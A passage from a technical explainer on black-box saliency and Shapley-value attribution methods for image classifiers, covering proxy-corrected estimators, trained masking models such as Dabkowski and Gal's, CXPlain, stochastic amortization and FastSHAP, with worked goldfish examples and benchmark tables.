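|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
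| Estimated gradient alone | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients (needs gradient access) | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX outperformed the other query-only methods in every column. It did slightly better than integrated gradients on digits but worse on ImageNet, as expected, since the error grows with image size. Cai and Wunder found that its ImageNet score approached that of integrated gradients as they added queries. GEEX also uses the blurred fill as its baseline, which may help it in that column, but it still led with the noise fill.

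The estimated gradient alone did worse than a random order on ImageNet. With the blurred fill, more queries would probably not have helped, because even an average of true gradients scored only 0.378.

### A cheap model plus a correction

The methods above all improve the choice of queries. A proxy method gets more out of the answers. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a cheap model $h$ to the classifier's answers $v$, calculate the cheap model's Shapley values exactly, and then estimate what it got wrong. By the linearity axiom,

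$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(h) + \phi_i(v - h).$$

The first term needs no queries beyond those used to train $h$. The explainer estimates the second term from the errors $v(S) - h(S)$ on sampled masks, and every error contributes to the estimate for every region. The sampling noise depends on the size of the errors rather than the size of the outputs, so a good proxy greatly reduces the noise.

The bowl in the goldfish image, with a Shapley value of 0.10, shows how much there is to gain. Suppose the explainer samples the eight combinations uniformly and doubles each output, counting it as positive if the bowl is visible and negative if it is hidden. The average is the bowl's value. Subtracting a proxy's prediction from each output before averaging gives these results:

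| Proxy | Standard deviation per mask | Masks for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 2,700 |
| A constant, 0.40 | 0.66 | 1,100 |
| The best weighted sum | 0.20 | 100 |

These figures exclude the queries used to fit the proxy. *Adalina* uses the simplest proxy, a constant that the explainer adjusts as query results come in. A constant has Shapley values of zero, so subtracting it changes only the noise.

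More flexible proxies can capture interactions as well. Witter and colleagues use ensembles of decision trees, for which a fast algorithm gives exact Shapley values. With 40 queries per feature for every method, they obtained these average squared errors, relative to the size of the true values, on eight datasets:

| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Tree proxy with correction | 0.000135 |
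| Leverage SHAP | 0.000457 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000876 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |

The tree proxy's error is 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's at a budget equivalent to 2,000 queries for 50 superpixels. With small budgets, the trees have too little data and do worse than KernelSHAP.

None of the eight datasets consists of images. On the larger ones, the model being explained was a collection of decision trees, which gives a tree proxy an advantage it would not have with an image classifier. The models for the smaller datasets were neural networks, and the tree proxy still did best on most of those datasets, so its success doesn't depend entirely on the model also being made of trees.

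### Does the correction remove bias?

If the explainer fits the proxy on some random masks and measures its errors on others, it can use those errors to correct the proxy's estimate. The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Witter and colleagues do this without extra queries by dividing the masks into ten groups. They train a proxy on nine groups, correct it with the tenth, repeat this for each group and average the ten results.

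If the explainer fits and corrects the proxy on the same masks, some bias remains. A tree model's errors are unusually small on the masks it was trained on, so the correction is too weak and the final scores stay too close to the proxy's. In the experiments, reusing the masks typically made the tree version's error 1.8 times as large, though it ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster. With a weighted sum as the proxy, the correction for Shapley values is exactly zero on reused masks, and the method is the same as Leverage SHAP.

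Reusing masks preserves consistency, meaning the scores become exact once the explainer has queried every possible mask. But 50 superpixels have too many possible masks to query them all, so consistency is little evidence that the scores are accurate after 2,000 queries.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to interactions between regions. Its method, ProxySHAP, reuses the masks, so it is consistent but not unbiased. With both small and large budgets, it had lower errors than two earlier interaction estimators on 54 datasets, including image tasks.

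For interactions, the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing the proxy's bias. Thies and colleagues prove a bound on its variance that grows with $\log d$ for single regions but with $d^{k-1}$ for groups of $k$ regions, where $d$ is the total number of regions. With 50 regions, $d^{k-1}$ is 50 for pairs and 2,500 for groups of three. They recommend correcting interaction scores mainly when there are fewer than 30 regions. With more regions and a limited number of queries, the proxy's uncorrected scores are the better choice.

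Fitting the proxy also uses part of the query budget. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tested a proxy with a weight for each pair of parts, for a variant of Shapley values that restricts the order in which parts can be added. With 10,000 queries in total, the proxy improved accuracy until fitting it took too large a share of them, which happened at about 1,024 parts, the number of cells in a 32 by 32 image grid.

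## How does a trained masking model explain an image in one pass?

The methods discussed so far send the classifier hundreds or thousands of queries for each image and start over with the next one. A masking model is a second network, trained in advance on many images, that can output a saliency map for a new image in a single forward pass. Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 masking model is fast enough for video, but training it required gradients from the classifier.

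### Sufficient and destroying regions

Training such a network requires a definition of a good mask. Dabkowski and Gal use the two kinds of region from their seal photograph: the smallest sufficient region, which is enough for a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one.

In the photograph of two goldfish, one fish is sufficient for the classifier to recognise the class, but destroying the classification requires removing both. In the toy image with a single goldfish, the destroying region is smaller than the sufficient one. If a probability above one half counts as confident, the head is sufficient only together with the tail or the bowl, while removing the head alone lowers the probability to 0.15. Dabkowski and Gal look for a single mask that lets the classifier recognise the class from the part inside it but not from the rest.

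### Optimising a mask for one image

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a destroying region separately for each image. Their mask $m$ is 1 where the image stays sharp and 0 where it is fully blurred. They minimise

$$\lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x,m)),$$

where $\Phi(x,m)$ is the partly blurred image and $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The sum is small when a small blurred area causes a large drop in probability. The gradient shows how each mask value should change to reduce the sum, so one step can adjust the whole mask. Fong and Vedaldi take 300 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

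In one photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They suspect that the training images for "chocolate sauce" contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at.

The optimisation can also find masks that fool the classifier without removing the object. In a photograph of a pole, an early version drew sharp artifacts in the sky and left the pole in place. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shift the mask slightly at random during optimisation.

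The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between a small area and a low probability, and the right balance isn't obvious. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this choice by fixing the area and looking for the mask of that size that maximizes the model's output. The explanation is the smallest such mask for which the output exceeds a chosen threshold.

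Optimising a mask for each image is still slow. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) uses 2,000 steps per image to find a small region that preserves a chosen output of the network.

### The training objective

Dabkowski and Gal train their masking model to minimise the loss

$$\lambda_1 TV(M) + \lambda_2 AV(M) - \log p_{\text{in}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{out}}^{\lambda_4}.$$

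Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the probability of the class when a baseline replaces everything outside the mask $M$, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is its probability when the baseline replaces everything inside.

The smoothness term, $TV(M)$, is the total variation of the mask, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It discourages masks made of fine patterns. Dabkowski and Gal show why this matters with a photograph of a tabby cat, which the classifier no longer recognises after a mask makes changes almost too faint to see.

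The area term, $AV(M)$, is the average mask value. Without it, the model could always output a mask that keeps the entire image.

The preservation term, $-\log p_{\text{in}}$, is near zero when the classifier is confident about the part inside the mask and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero.

The destruction term, $\lambda_3\, p_{\text{out}}^{\lambda_4}$, penalises any probability that remains after the masked region is removed. Dabkowski and Gal set $\lambda_3$ to 5 and $\lambda_4$ to 0.3, so lowering the remaining probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss by 0.63. Without the exponent, the reduction would be only 0.045, and training would put little pressure on the model to remove the last traces of evidence.

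The other published weights, 10 for smoothness and 0.001 for area, do not fit the literal definitions of those terms. The area term could never exceed 0.001, while a sharp-edged square 100 pixels wide would add 4,000 to the smoothness term. Since the published masks are sharp, the software presumably scales these terms differently.

The weights can change which mask is best. For the toy image of the goldfish, with the smoothness term left out and an area weight of 2, the best candidates have these losses (the totals may differ by 0.01 because of rounding):

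| Regions in the mask | Preservation | Destruction | Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.80 | 2.83 | 0.67 | 4.30 |
| Head and tail | 0.16 | 2.83 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Head and bowl | 0.60 | 2.04 | 1.33 | 3.97 |
| Whole image | 0.05 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 4.09 |

The best mask contains the head and the bowl, although the tail supports the head much more than the bowl does. This is because the tail, left alone outside the mask, gives "goldfish" a probability of only 0.05, while the bowl left alone would give 0.15. The exponent greatly increases the effect of this small difference. With an area weight of 1, the best mask would be the whole image, and with a weight of 4 it would be the head alone.

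### From an image and a class to a mask

The masking model receives an image and a class selector, which specifies the class to explain. Its first half, the encoder, is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and Dabkowski and Gal keep its weights fixed. The encoder turns the image into feature maps at five scales. The coarsest is a 7 by 7 grid with a list of features at each position.

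A feature filter compares this grid with the selected class $s$:

$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^\top C_s).$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the list of features at position $(i,j)$, and $C_s$ is a list of the same length that the model learns for the class. The function $\sigma$ converts the match between the two lists into a number between 0 and 1. Features that match the class pass through almost unchanged, and the filter suppresses the others. This gives a rough estimate of where the class is in the image.

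The remaining layers repeatedly double the resolution. After each doubling, they combine the result with the encoder's feature map at the same scale, which restores outlines that the 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to show. This design, called a U-Net, was first used to segment biomedical images. The final layer produces two numbers per position, $C_0$ and $C_1$, and the mask value is $|C_0|/(|C_0|+|C_1|)$. The mask has a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to full size.

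If training always supplied the correct class, the model would learn to ignore the selector and mark whatever object dominates the image. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supply a fake label in 30% of cases, naming a class that isn't in the image, and apply only the area term. The best mask in these cases is empty, so the model has to use the selector to get them right. After training, its mask for "desk" left out a cat in the same photograph, and it produced no mask for "Irish setter" when the image didn't contain one.

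However, training with fake labels ignores the classifier's output, which is a drawback when the classifier makes a mistake. In the example from RISE, the classifier predicted "cow" for a photograph of sheep because one of the sheep was black. A masking model trained with fake labels learns to return an empty mask for "cow" in such a photograph, even though the user needs to see what caused the error. Dabkowski and Gal's localisation tests always supply the true class, so they do not show how the masking model handles the classifier's mistakes.

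The baseline that fills the masked regions changes at random during training. Half the time it is a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise. With a single baseline, the model could learn masks that work only with that baseline. Dabkowski and Gal report that varying it greatly improves the masks.

### Speed and training cost

Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking model on 250,000 images for each of three classifiers, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The masking models produce over 100 saliency maps a second for images of 224 by 224 pixels on a standard graphics card, four times the rate needed for video at 25 frames a second. A conference reviewer asked whether this figure included the time to resize larger photographs, which would matter for live camera images.

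The fake-label cases need no classifier evaluations, so one pass through the training images takes about 350,000 evaluations instead of the maximum of 500,000. Optimising masks takes the same number of evaluations for nearly 1,200 images with Fong and Vedaldi's 300 steps, or for 175 images with 2,000 steps. Several training passes would raise these numbers in proportion.

### Localisation and the crop test

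Dabkowski and Gal evaluated the maps by drawing the tightest box around all mask values above 0.5 and comparing it with boxes people had drawn around the object. A localisation counts as correct if the area the two boxes share is more than half the total area they cover.

They also introduced a saliency metric based on cropping. The crop is the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region. They enlarge it to the classifier's input size and calculate

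$$s(a,p) = \log(\max(a,0.05)) - \log(p),$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class for the crop. Lower scores are better. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to a crop that covers a quarter of the image, the score is −1.28. The same probability for the whole image scores 0.11. Cropping also prevents a mask from scoring well through faint patterns that fool the classifier, because the pixels inside the crop are unaltered apart from the resizing.

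For GoogLeNet, the results were:

| Map or box | Localisation error | Crop metric |
|---|---|---|
| Human-drawn boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient saliency | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks | 43.1% | Not reported |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

The masking model beat every other automatic method in the table, including excitation backprop, which traces a class score back through the network. The comparison with Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks is weak evidence about faithfulness, though. They did not expect their method to do well at localisation, because it is designed to find the smallest part of the image that matters. For a Pekinese dog, it marks only the face. If the classifier recognises the breed by its face, this map is correct, but the box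 around the marked area is probably too small to count as a hit.

The crop metric has a similar problem. Human-drawn boxes score best, although the people who drew them knew nothing about GoogLeNet. A method that only found the object would therefore do well. A conference reviewer also pointed out that stretching a small crop to full size changes its scale and proportions, so the score depends partly on how well the classifier handles such changes.

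### In what sense is the classifier a black box?

Dabkowski and Gal say in their abstract that the method works for "any differentiable image classifier", which is more accurate than the "black box" of their title. The preservation and destruction terms both depend on the classifier's output, so reducing them in training requires the gradient of that output with respect to each mask value.

After training, the user has to query the classifier at most once, to find its top label. A company could train a masking model on its own classifier and give it to customers who have no access to gradients. The method is real-time but not query-only, because training uses the classifier's gradients. Some later one-pass explainers learn from queries alone.

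Because the masking model doesn't query the classifier, its map is a prediction of what the classifier relies on. If a provider replaced the classifier, RISE would produce a new map from the new version's outputs, while the masking model would keep producing the old one. Sarpong and Commey note that a learned mask predictor is an additional model whose validity needs checking.

### The classifier's evidence or just the object?

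The encoder could recognise ImageNet classes before the masking model was trained, so the model might locate a goldfish without learning anything about the classifier. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. Both classifiers may have relied on the same parts of the image, or the masking model may have found the object in both cases. One reviewer said it was unclear whose saliency the maps showed.

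The classifier seems to have had some influence on the masks. The model trained on AlexNet produced larger masks and had an error of 39.8%, despite using the same encoder. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet, a weaker classifier, needs more evidence. Masks for "ski" also extended beyond the skis to their surroundings.

Recent work on optimised masks gives more reason to expect classifiers to differ. Trędowicz and colleagues found that different architectures often relied on different sufficient regions, although the masks preserved their outputs about equally well. But their networks included vision transformers, while GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are both convolutional and may be more alike.

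To address the concern that a pretrained encoder might bring in its own biases, Dabkowski and Gal trained a smaller masking model from random initial weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images. The model explained a classifier with 92% accuracy. Its masks were clear enough for a person to recognise the objects, so they concluded that the method doesn't depend on a pretrained encoder. This only partly addresses the concern, because training on labelled images with a good classifier could still teach the model to find objects, and a recognisable object doesn't show that the classifier relied on all of it. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masking model might have biases of its own.

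Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, also trained their explainer from scratch so that a pretrained network wouldn't bias it. It returns a separate mask for every class in a single pass. Their training also back-propagates through the classifier and uses an objective with terms for preservation, destruction, area and smoothness. They use the true labels of the training images to decide which masks should show an object, and penalise the area of the other masks. As with the fake labels, relying on true labels can suppress the map for a wrong prediction. They acknowledge that the classifier's own predictions might be a better guide if the classifier often predicted classes that weren't in the training images.

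### Masks for any possible classifier

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, wanted maps that show every part of an image a classifier could use, regardless of which parts a particular classifier relies on. In their example, each image consists of two copies of the same picture side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. The masks for these classifiers should mark different halves, while a classifier-agnostic mask should mark both.

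Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the classifier a little further on both ordinary images and images with the masked region removed, so that it learns to use any evidence the mask missed. The second draws a classifier from the saved earlier and current versions, then updates the masking model to make that classifier's prediction from the rest of the image as uncertain as possible. A penalty on mask area keeps the masks small.

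This classifier-agnostic masking model had a localisation error of 36.1% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% for the same model trained against a fixed classifier. The fixed-classifier version often fooled the classifier instead of removing the object. When Żołna and colleagues hid the regions that version marked, most of the classifiers they tested failed. But accuracy rose sharply when they filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, so the masks must have left much of the evidence in place. Filling the gaps left by the classifier-agnostic masks made little difference.

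Dabkowski and Gal's model also used a fixed classifier but reached 36.7%, compared with 53.5% for the weaker version, which had no smoothness or preservation term. The weaker version's failures show that training on many images isn't enough to prevent deceptive masks.

Żołna and colleagues also trained both networks on only 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The localisation error was 39% to 40% on the classes seen in training and 40% to 43% on the others. The masking model had evidently learned to find objects in general. A map can therefore have a low localisation error without describing any particular classifier. For the classifier that identifies polar bears by their snow, such a map would still mark the bear, and a developer might miss the shortcut.

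*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared the fixed-classifier and classifier-agnostic approaches more systematically. Masks were best when training used both the part of the image inside the mask and the part outside it, as in Dabkowski and Gal's objective. On the ImageNet validation set, the localisation error was 39.7% with a fixed classifier and 35.8% with the classifier-agnostic approach. Phang and colleagues stress that the two approaches suit different questions, and that classifier-agnostic maps may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

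An explainer can also encode the prediction in its mask if it is trained together with the network that predicts from the masked image, as *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows. For example, it might keep a patch on the left for every cat and one on the right for every dog. The network could learn this code and classify the images correctly even if the patches showed nothing relevant. Dabkowski and Gal's classifier is fixed, so it cannot learn a new code, though a mask can still exploit its existing weaknesses.

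Phang and colleagues also ran two checks on whether the maps reflect what classifiers use. In the first, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. The new classifiers' accuracy dropped steeply whichever kind of masking model had ranked the pixels. This shows that the maps mark useful information, but not that a map describes one particular classifier, because the classifier-agnostic maps led to the same steep drop.

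In the second check, they randomised the classifier's weights layer by layer, and the maps changed more as more layers were randomised. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their masking model takes the classifier's internal activations as input, so its maps would probably change even if it had only learned to find objects. Their model also needs more access to the classifier than Dabkowski and Gal's finished model, because it requires these activations for every new map.

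However, reading the activations makes training easier. The masking model of Phang and colleagues has only two convolutional layers. With the classifier-agnostic approach, it reached a localisation error of 38.5% after training on ten images per class, or 10,000 in total, compared with Dabkowski and Gal's 250,000. Training on 125 images from each of 100 classes gave a worse result, so having a wide range of classes mattered more than having many images of each. Training still took as many steps as one pass through the full ImageNet training set, so the method reduced the number of images far more than the number of classifier evaluations.

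## Can a one-pass explainer be trained from queries alone?

Dabkowski and Gal's masking model needed the classifier's gradients in training because its mask went into the classifier. An explainer can train without those gradients if its output never passes through the classifier. The classifier then only supplies the explainer's training targets, and back-propagation stays inside the explainer.

The explainer can be trained on finished explanations of many training images, or on noisy estimates of those explanations that take less computation. It can also be trained on the classifier's outputs for randomly masked images, by fitting them with the same regression that KernelSHAP solves for one image at a time.

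### Imitating explanations computed in advance

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, compute their training targets by removing one part of the input at a time. For each part $i$, they record how much the classifier's error against the true label $y$ rises:

$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \mathcal{L}(y, f(X \setminus \{i\})) - \mathcal{L}(y, f(X)).$$

Here $X \setminus \{i\}$ is the image without part $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Dividing each part's rise in loss by the sum of all the rises gives that part's share of the total. A separate network then learns to predict these shares from the unaltered image. Computing the shares for $N$ training images of $p$ parts each takes $N(p+1)$ queries.

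In the toy goldfish image, removing the head raises the error by 1.85, removing the tail by 0.55 and removing the bowl by 0.11. The targets are therefore 74%, 22% and 4%.

The explainer also learns any errors in its targets. In the photograph of two goldfish, removing either fish alone leaves the probability unchanged, so the shares are zero divided by zero. If a water plant adds slightly to the probability, the plant gets a share of 100%.

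The need for true labels also limits the method, because the map shows what helped the classifier predict the correct label. For RISE's photograph of sheep, the targets would describe the evidence for "sheep" but wouldn't explain the mistaken prediction of "cow". Schwab and Karlen note that someone with an image's true label doesn't need the trained explainer, since the shares already explain the prediction.

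Researchers tested CXPlain on 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras by hiding the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Hiding CXPlain's pixels lowered the classifier's confidence significantly more than hiding those chosen by LIME, the best competing method. On handwritten digits, CXPlain did about as well as DeepSHAP, which needs access to the network's internals. A test based on removing pixels suits CXPlain because its training targets measure the effect of removal.

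In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained an explainer to imitate Shapley values instead. Their classifiers used BERT, a pretrained language model, and the parts were words or pieces of words. They first showed that KernelSHAP is unstable on text. With 200 queries per restaurant review, two runs with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 0.16 and shared only about one of their top five words. With 8,000 queries, the correlation rose to 0.63. Permutation sampling with 25 orders reached 0.84 but took 184 seconds per review.

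Yang and colleagues computed permutation-sampling scores for 25,000 reviews and trained a second BERT network to predict them. It explains a text in less than 50 milliseconds, up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 queries. They then compared each method's scores with those from permutation sampling:

| Method | Rank correlation, reviews | Rank correlation, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
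| KernelSHAP, 200 queries | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 queries | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 queries | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The sentence pairs come from a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison somewhat favours the trained explainer, because the same procedure produced its training targets and the reference scores.

The trained network returns the same scores every time it explains a given text, but those scores aren't necessarily correct. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds, the resulting explainers' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.77 with one another. The randomness now comes from training, so a user with only one explainer can't see it.

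Good targets also take a long time to compute. Yang and colleagues report that about 5,000 reviews are enough for good results, but computing their targets at 184 seconds each takes 255 hours on one graphics processor. In the same time, KernelSHAP with 2,000 queries could explain about 27,500 reviews.

### Why noisy targets can be enough

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found that the targets needn't be accurate as long as their errors average out. Suppose the tail's true Shapley value is 0.20 in many similar goldfish photographs, and a cheap estimator returns either 0.05 or 0.35 with equal probability. If the explainer predicts $p$ for all these photographs, its average squared error is

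$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p-0.05)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-0.35)^2 = (p-0.20)^2 + 0.0225.$$

The 0.0225 is the variance of the noise and does not depend on $p$. The best prediction is therefore 0.20, a value that never occurs among the targets.

Now suppose the estimator is also biased and returns values that are 0.10 too low on average. The targets are −0.05 and 0.25, and the best prediction is 0.10. Training on more photographs brings the explainer closer to 0.10, not to 0.20. In general, for a prediction $a(x)$ and a noisy target $\tilde a(x)$,

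$$\mathbb{E}\|a(x)-\tilde a(x)\|^2 = \|a(x)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a(x)]\|^2 + \text{noise variance},$$

so training pulls the explainer toward the average target, whether or not that average is correct.

Each image has only one noisy target, so the network averages across images that it treats as similar. A network that memorised every target would also reproduce the noise. Covert and colleagues prove that noisier targets slow convergence for a linear explainer, and they warn that extreme noise can make training fail.

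One test used Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with each image divided into 196 patches. The reference values came from KernelSHAP with a million queries per image. Even when the training targets used 512 queries, the explainer's predictions were much more accurate than the targets themselves, and they matched the accuracy of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 queries. Targets from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a substantial bias, gave poor results, as expected from the theory.

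Training can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who only wants to explain the training images. In one comparison, Covert and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 2,440 queries per image but used only 2,257 per image to compute the explainer's training targets, to make up for the computation spent on training. The trained explainer had the lower error at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. LIME was harder to imitate because the scale of its scores varies from image to image, but the explainer still improved on its training targets.

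### FastSHAP's loss and training loop

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, do without target explanations altogether. Their explainer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,s}\left[\left(v_{x,y}(s) - v_{x,y}(\mathbf{0}) - s^\top\phi(x,y;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a training image, $y$ a randomly chosen class and $s$ a mask drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. The output for the masked image is $v_{x,y}(s)$, and $v_{x,y}(\mathbf{0})$ is the output with everything hidden. The explainer, a network with weights $\theta$, produces the scores $\phi$, and $s^\top\phi$ adds up the scores of the visible parts. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each image, while FastSHAP looks for one set of network weights that solves it for all images.

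The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of images and let the explainer predict scores for every class.
2. Optionally correct the scores so that they add up to the right total.
3. Draw several random masks for each image, preferably in complementary pairs, and look up the outputs for the masked images.
4. Compare each output with the sum of the visible parts' scores, and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared error.

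The masks don't depend on the explainer, so the outputs in step 3 are fixed numbers and the loop needs no gradient from the classifier.

A single mask can push even a perfect explainer towards a wrong answer. For example, showing only the goldfish's head raises the output by 0.40, although the head's Shapley value is 0.60. Only the average over many masks pushes an explainer towards the correct answer.

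The correction in step 2 matters because the loss alone does not guarantee that the scores have the right total. For the goldfish, the loss is smallest when the head, tail and bowl score 0.52, 0.12 and 0.02, which add up to 0.66 instead of 0.90. Normalisation adds a third of the missing 0.24 to each score, giving 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the exact Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues prove that normalisation never increases the total squared error, and that a normalised explainer that minimises the loss returns exact Shapley values. The second proof assumes unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation.

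On census data, normalising during training reduced the average distance to the true values from 0.050 to 0.023. Jethani and colleagues left normalisation out of their image tests and found the maps were still good. This is expected if training works well, because the missing correction shifts all scores by the same amount without changing their ranking.

### Querying only ordinary images

Step 3 requires an output for every masked image, which could take millions of queries. By default, FastSHAP gets these outputs from a masked-input surrogate, a separate network trained to predict the classifier's output for a complete image from a copy with random parts hidden. Training the surrogate takes only one classifier query per image, using the complete image, because the saved output is the target for every masked copy.

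FastSHAP's surrogate avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, but it changes what the map describes. An ideal surrogate returns the classifier's average output over all images that share the visible parts, so FastSHAP estimates Shapley values under conditional removal. Jethani and colleagues say these explanations reflect the information each part carries, not how the model computes its output.

In the dataset where bears and snow always appear together, this gives the bear and the snow equal credit, even if the classifier ignores the bear. A second classifier that detected bears and ignored snow would produce the same outputs on all the training images. The surrogates for the two classifiers would then have identical training data, so FastSHAP could not distinguish the classifiers. More training on these images would not help, because the classifiers' outputs differ only on images that show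 a bear without snow or snow without a bear.

FastSHAP also works with a fixed baseline or with marginal removal. With either method, the map describes how the classifier itself responds to altered inputs, but training has to query the classifier with those inputs. Jethani and colleagues tested both methods on tabular bank-marketing data, where other estimators needed at least 200 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

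### FastSHAP's accuracy

On three other tabular datasets, Jethani and colleagues measured how many model evaluations per explanation other methods needed to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's one-pass Shapley value estimates. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000, or 250 to 1,000 with paired sampling. The best version of permutation sampling needed 200 to 500. All the methods explained the same surrogate, so the comparison measures estimation error but not how well the surrogate represents the classifier.

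Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images with 196 superpixels, so Jethani and colleagues computed exclusion scores (lower is better) and inclusion scores (higher is better). These are similar to deletion and insertion scores, but are computed by removing or adding whole superpixels and measuring how often the top label matches the classifier's original one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
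|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion scores, and KernelSHAP with the surrogate had the best inclusion scores. Since both estimate the same Shapley values, the table can't show which comes closer to them. FastSHAP's lead over Grad-CAM on Imagenette is within the margin of error, and Grad-CAM leads when the curves track log-odds instead of the top label.

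Jethani and colleagues labelled the partly hidden images with an evaluation network they had trained in nearly the same way as the surrogate. This may favour the methods that use the surrogate. It also means that the test, like the training, never ran the classifier on a masked image.

### When does training pay for itself?

On Imagenette, FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP took 1,089 minutes to explain 1,000 images, or about 65 seconds each, so FastSHAP takes less total time, including training, beyond about 135 images. On CIFAR-10, which has five times as many training images, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and KernelSHAP took 454 minutes per 1,000 images, which raises the threshold to about 1,530 images.

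These figures depend heavily on the method used for comparison. RISE averaged 0.67 seconds per image in the recent benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. The hardware and networks were different, but compared with a method that fast, 146 minutes of training would start to save time only after about 13,000 images. Grad-CAM needs no training and took 0.30 minutes per 1,000 Imagenette images, so someone with access to the network's internals would have to explain more than half a million images before FastSHAP saved any time.

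The comparison changes greatly when measured in queries instead of minutes. This Imagenette split has 9,469 training images, and KernelSHAP by default uses 2,440 queries per image for 196 superpixels.

| Source of the training data | Queries to the classifier | Images KernelSHAP could explain instead |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, one query per image | 9,469 | 4 |
| CXPlain, 197 queries per image | 1.9 million | 765 |
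| Noisy targets, 512 queries per image | 4.8 million | 1,987 |
| FastSHAP without a surrogate | 6.1 million | About 2,500 |

The last row assumes 32 new masks per image in each of 20 passes through the training set. With the surrogate, FastSHAP needs so few queries that a provider's fees would hardly matter. Even with a quarter of the images, or about 2,370 queries, FastSHAP outperformed most of the other methods. KernelSHAP uses more queries than that for a single image.

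The saving in queries comes from the surrogate, not from the one-pass explainer. KernelSHAP with the surrogate needs the same 9,469 queries, and the noisy targets could come from a surrogate too. The explainer adds speed by replacing thousands of surrogate evaluations per image with one forward pass. The choice between the training methods matters less if computing time also counts. Covert and colleagues found that FastSHAP and noisy targets were about equally accurate for the same amount of computation.

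### Building the explanation into the model

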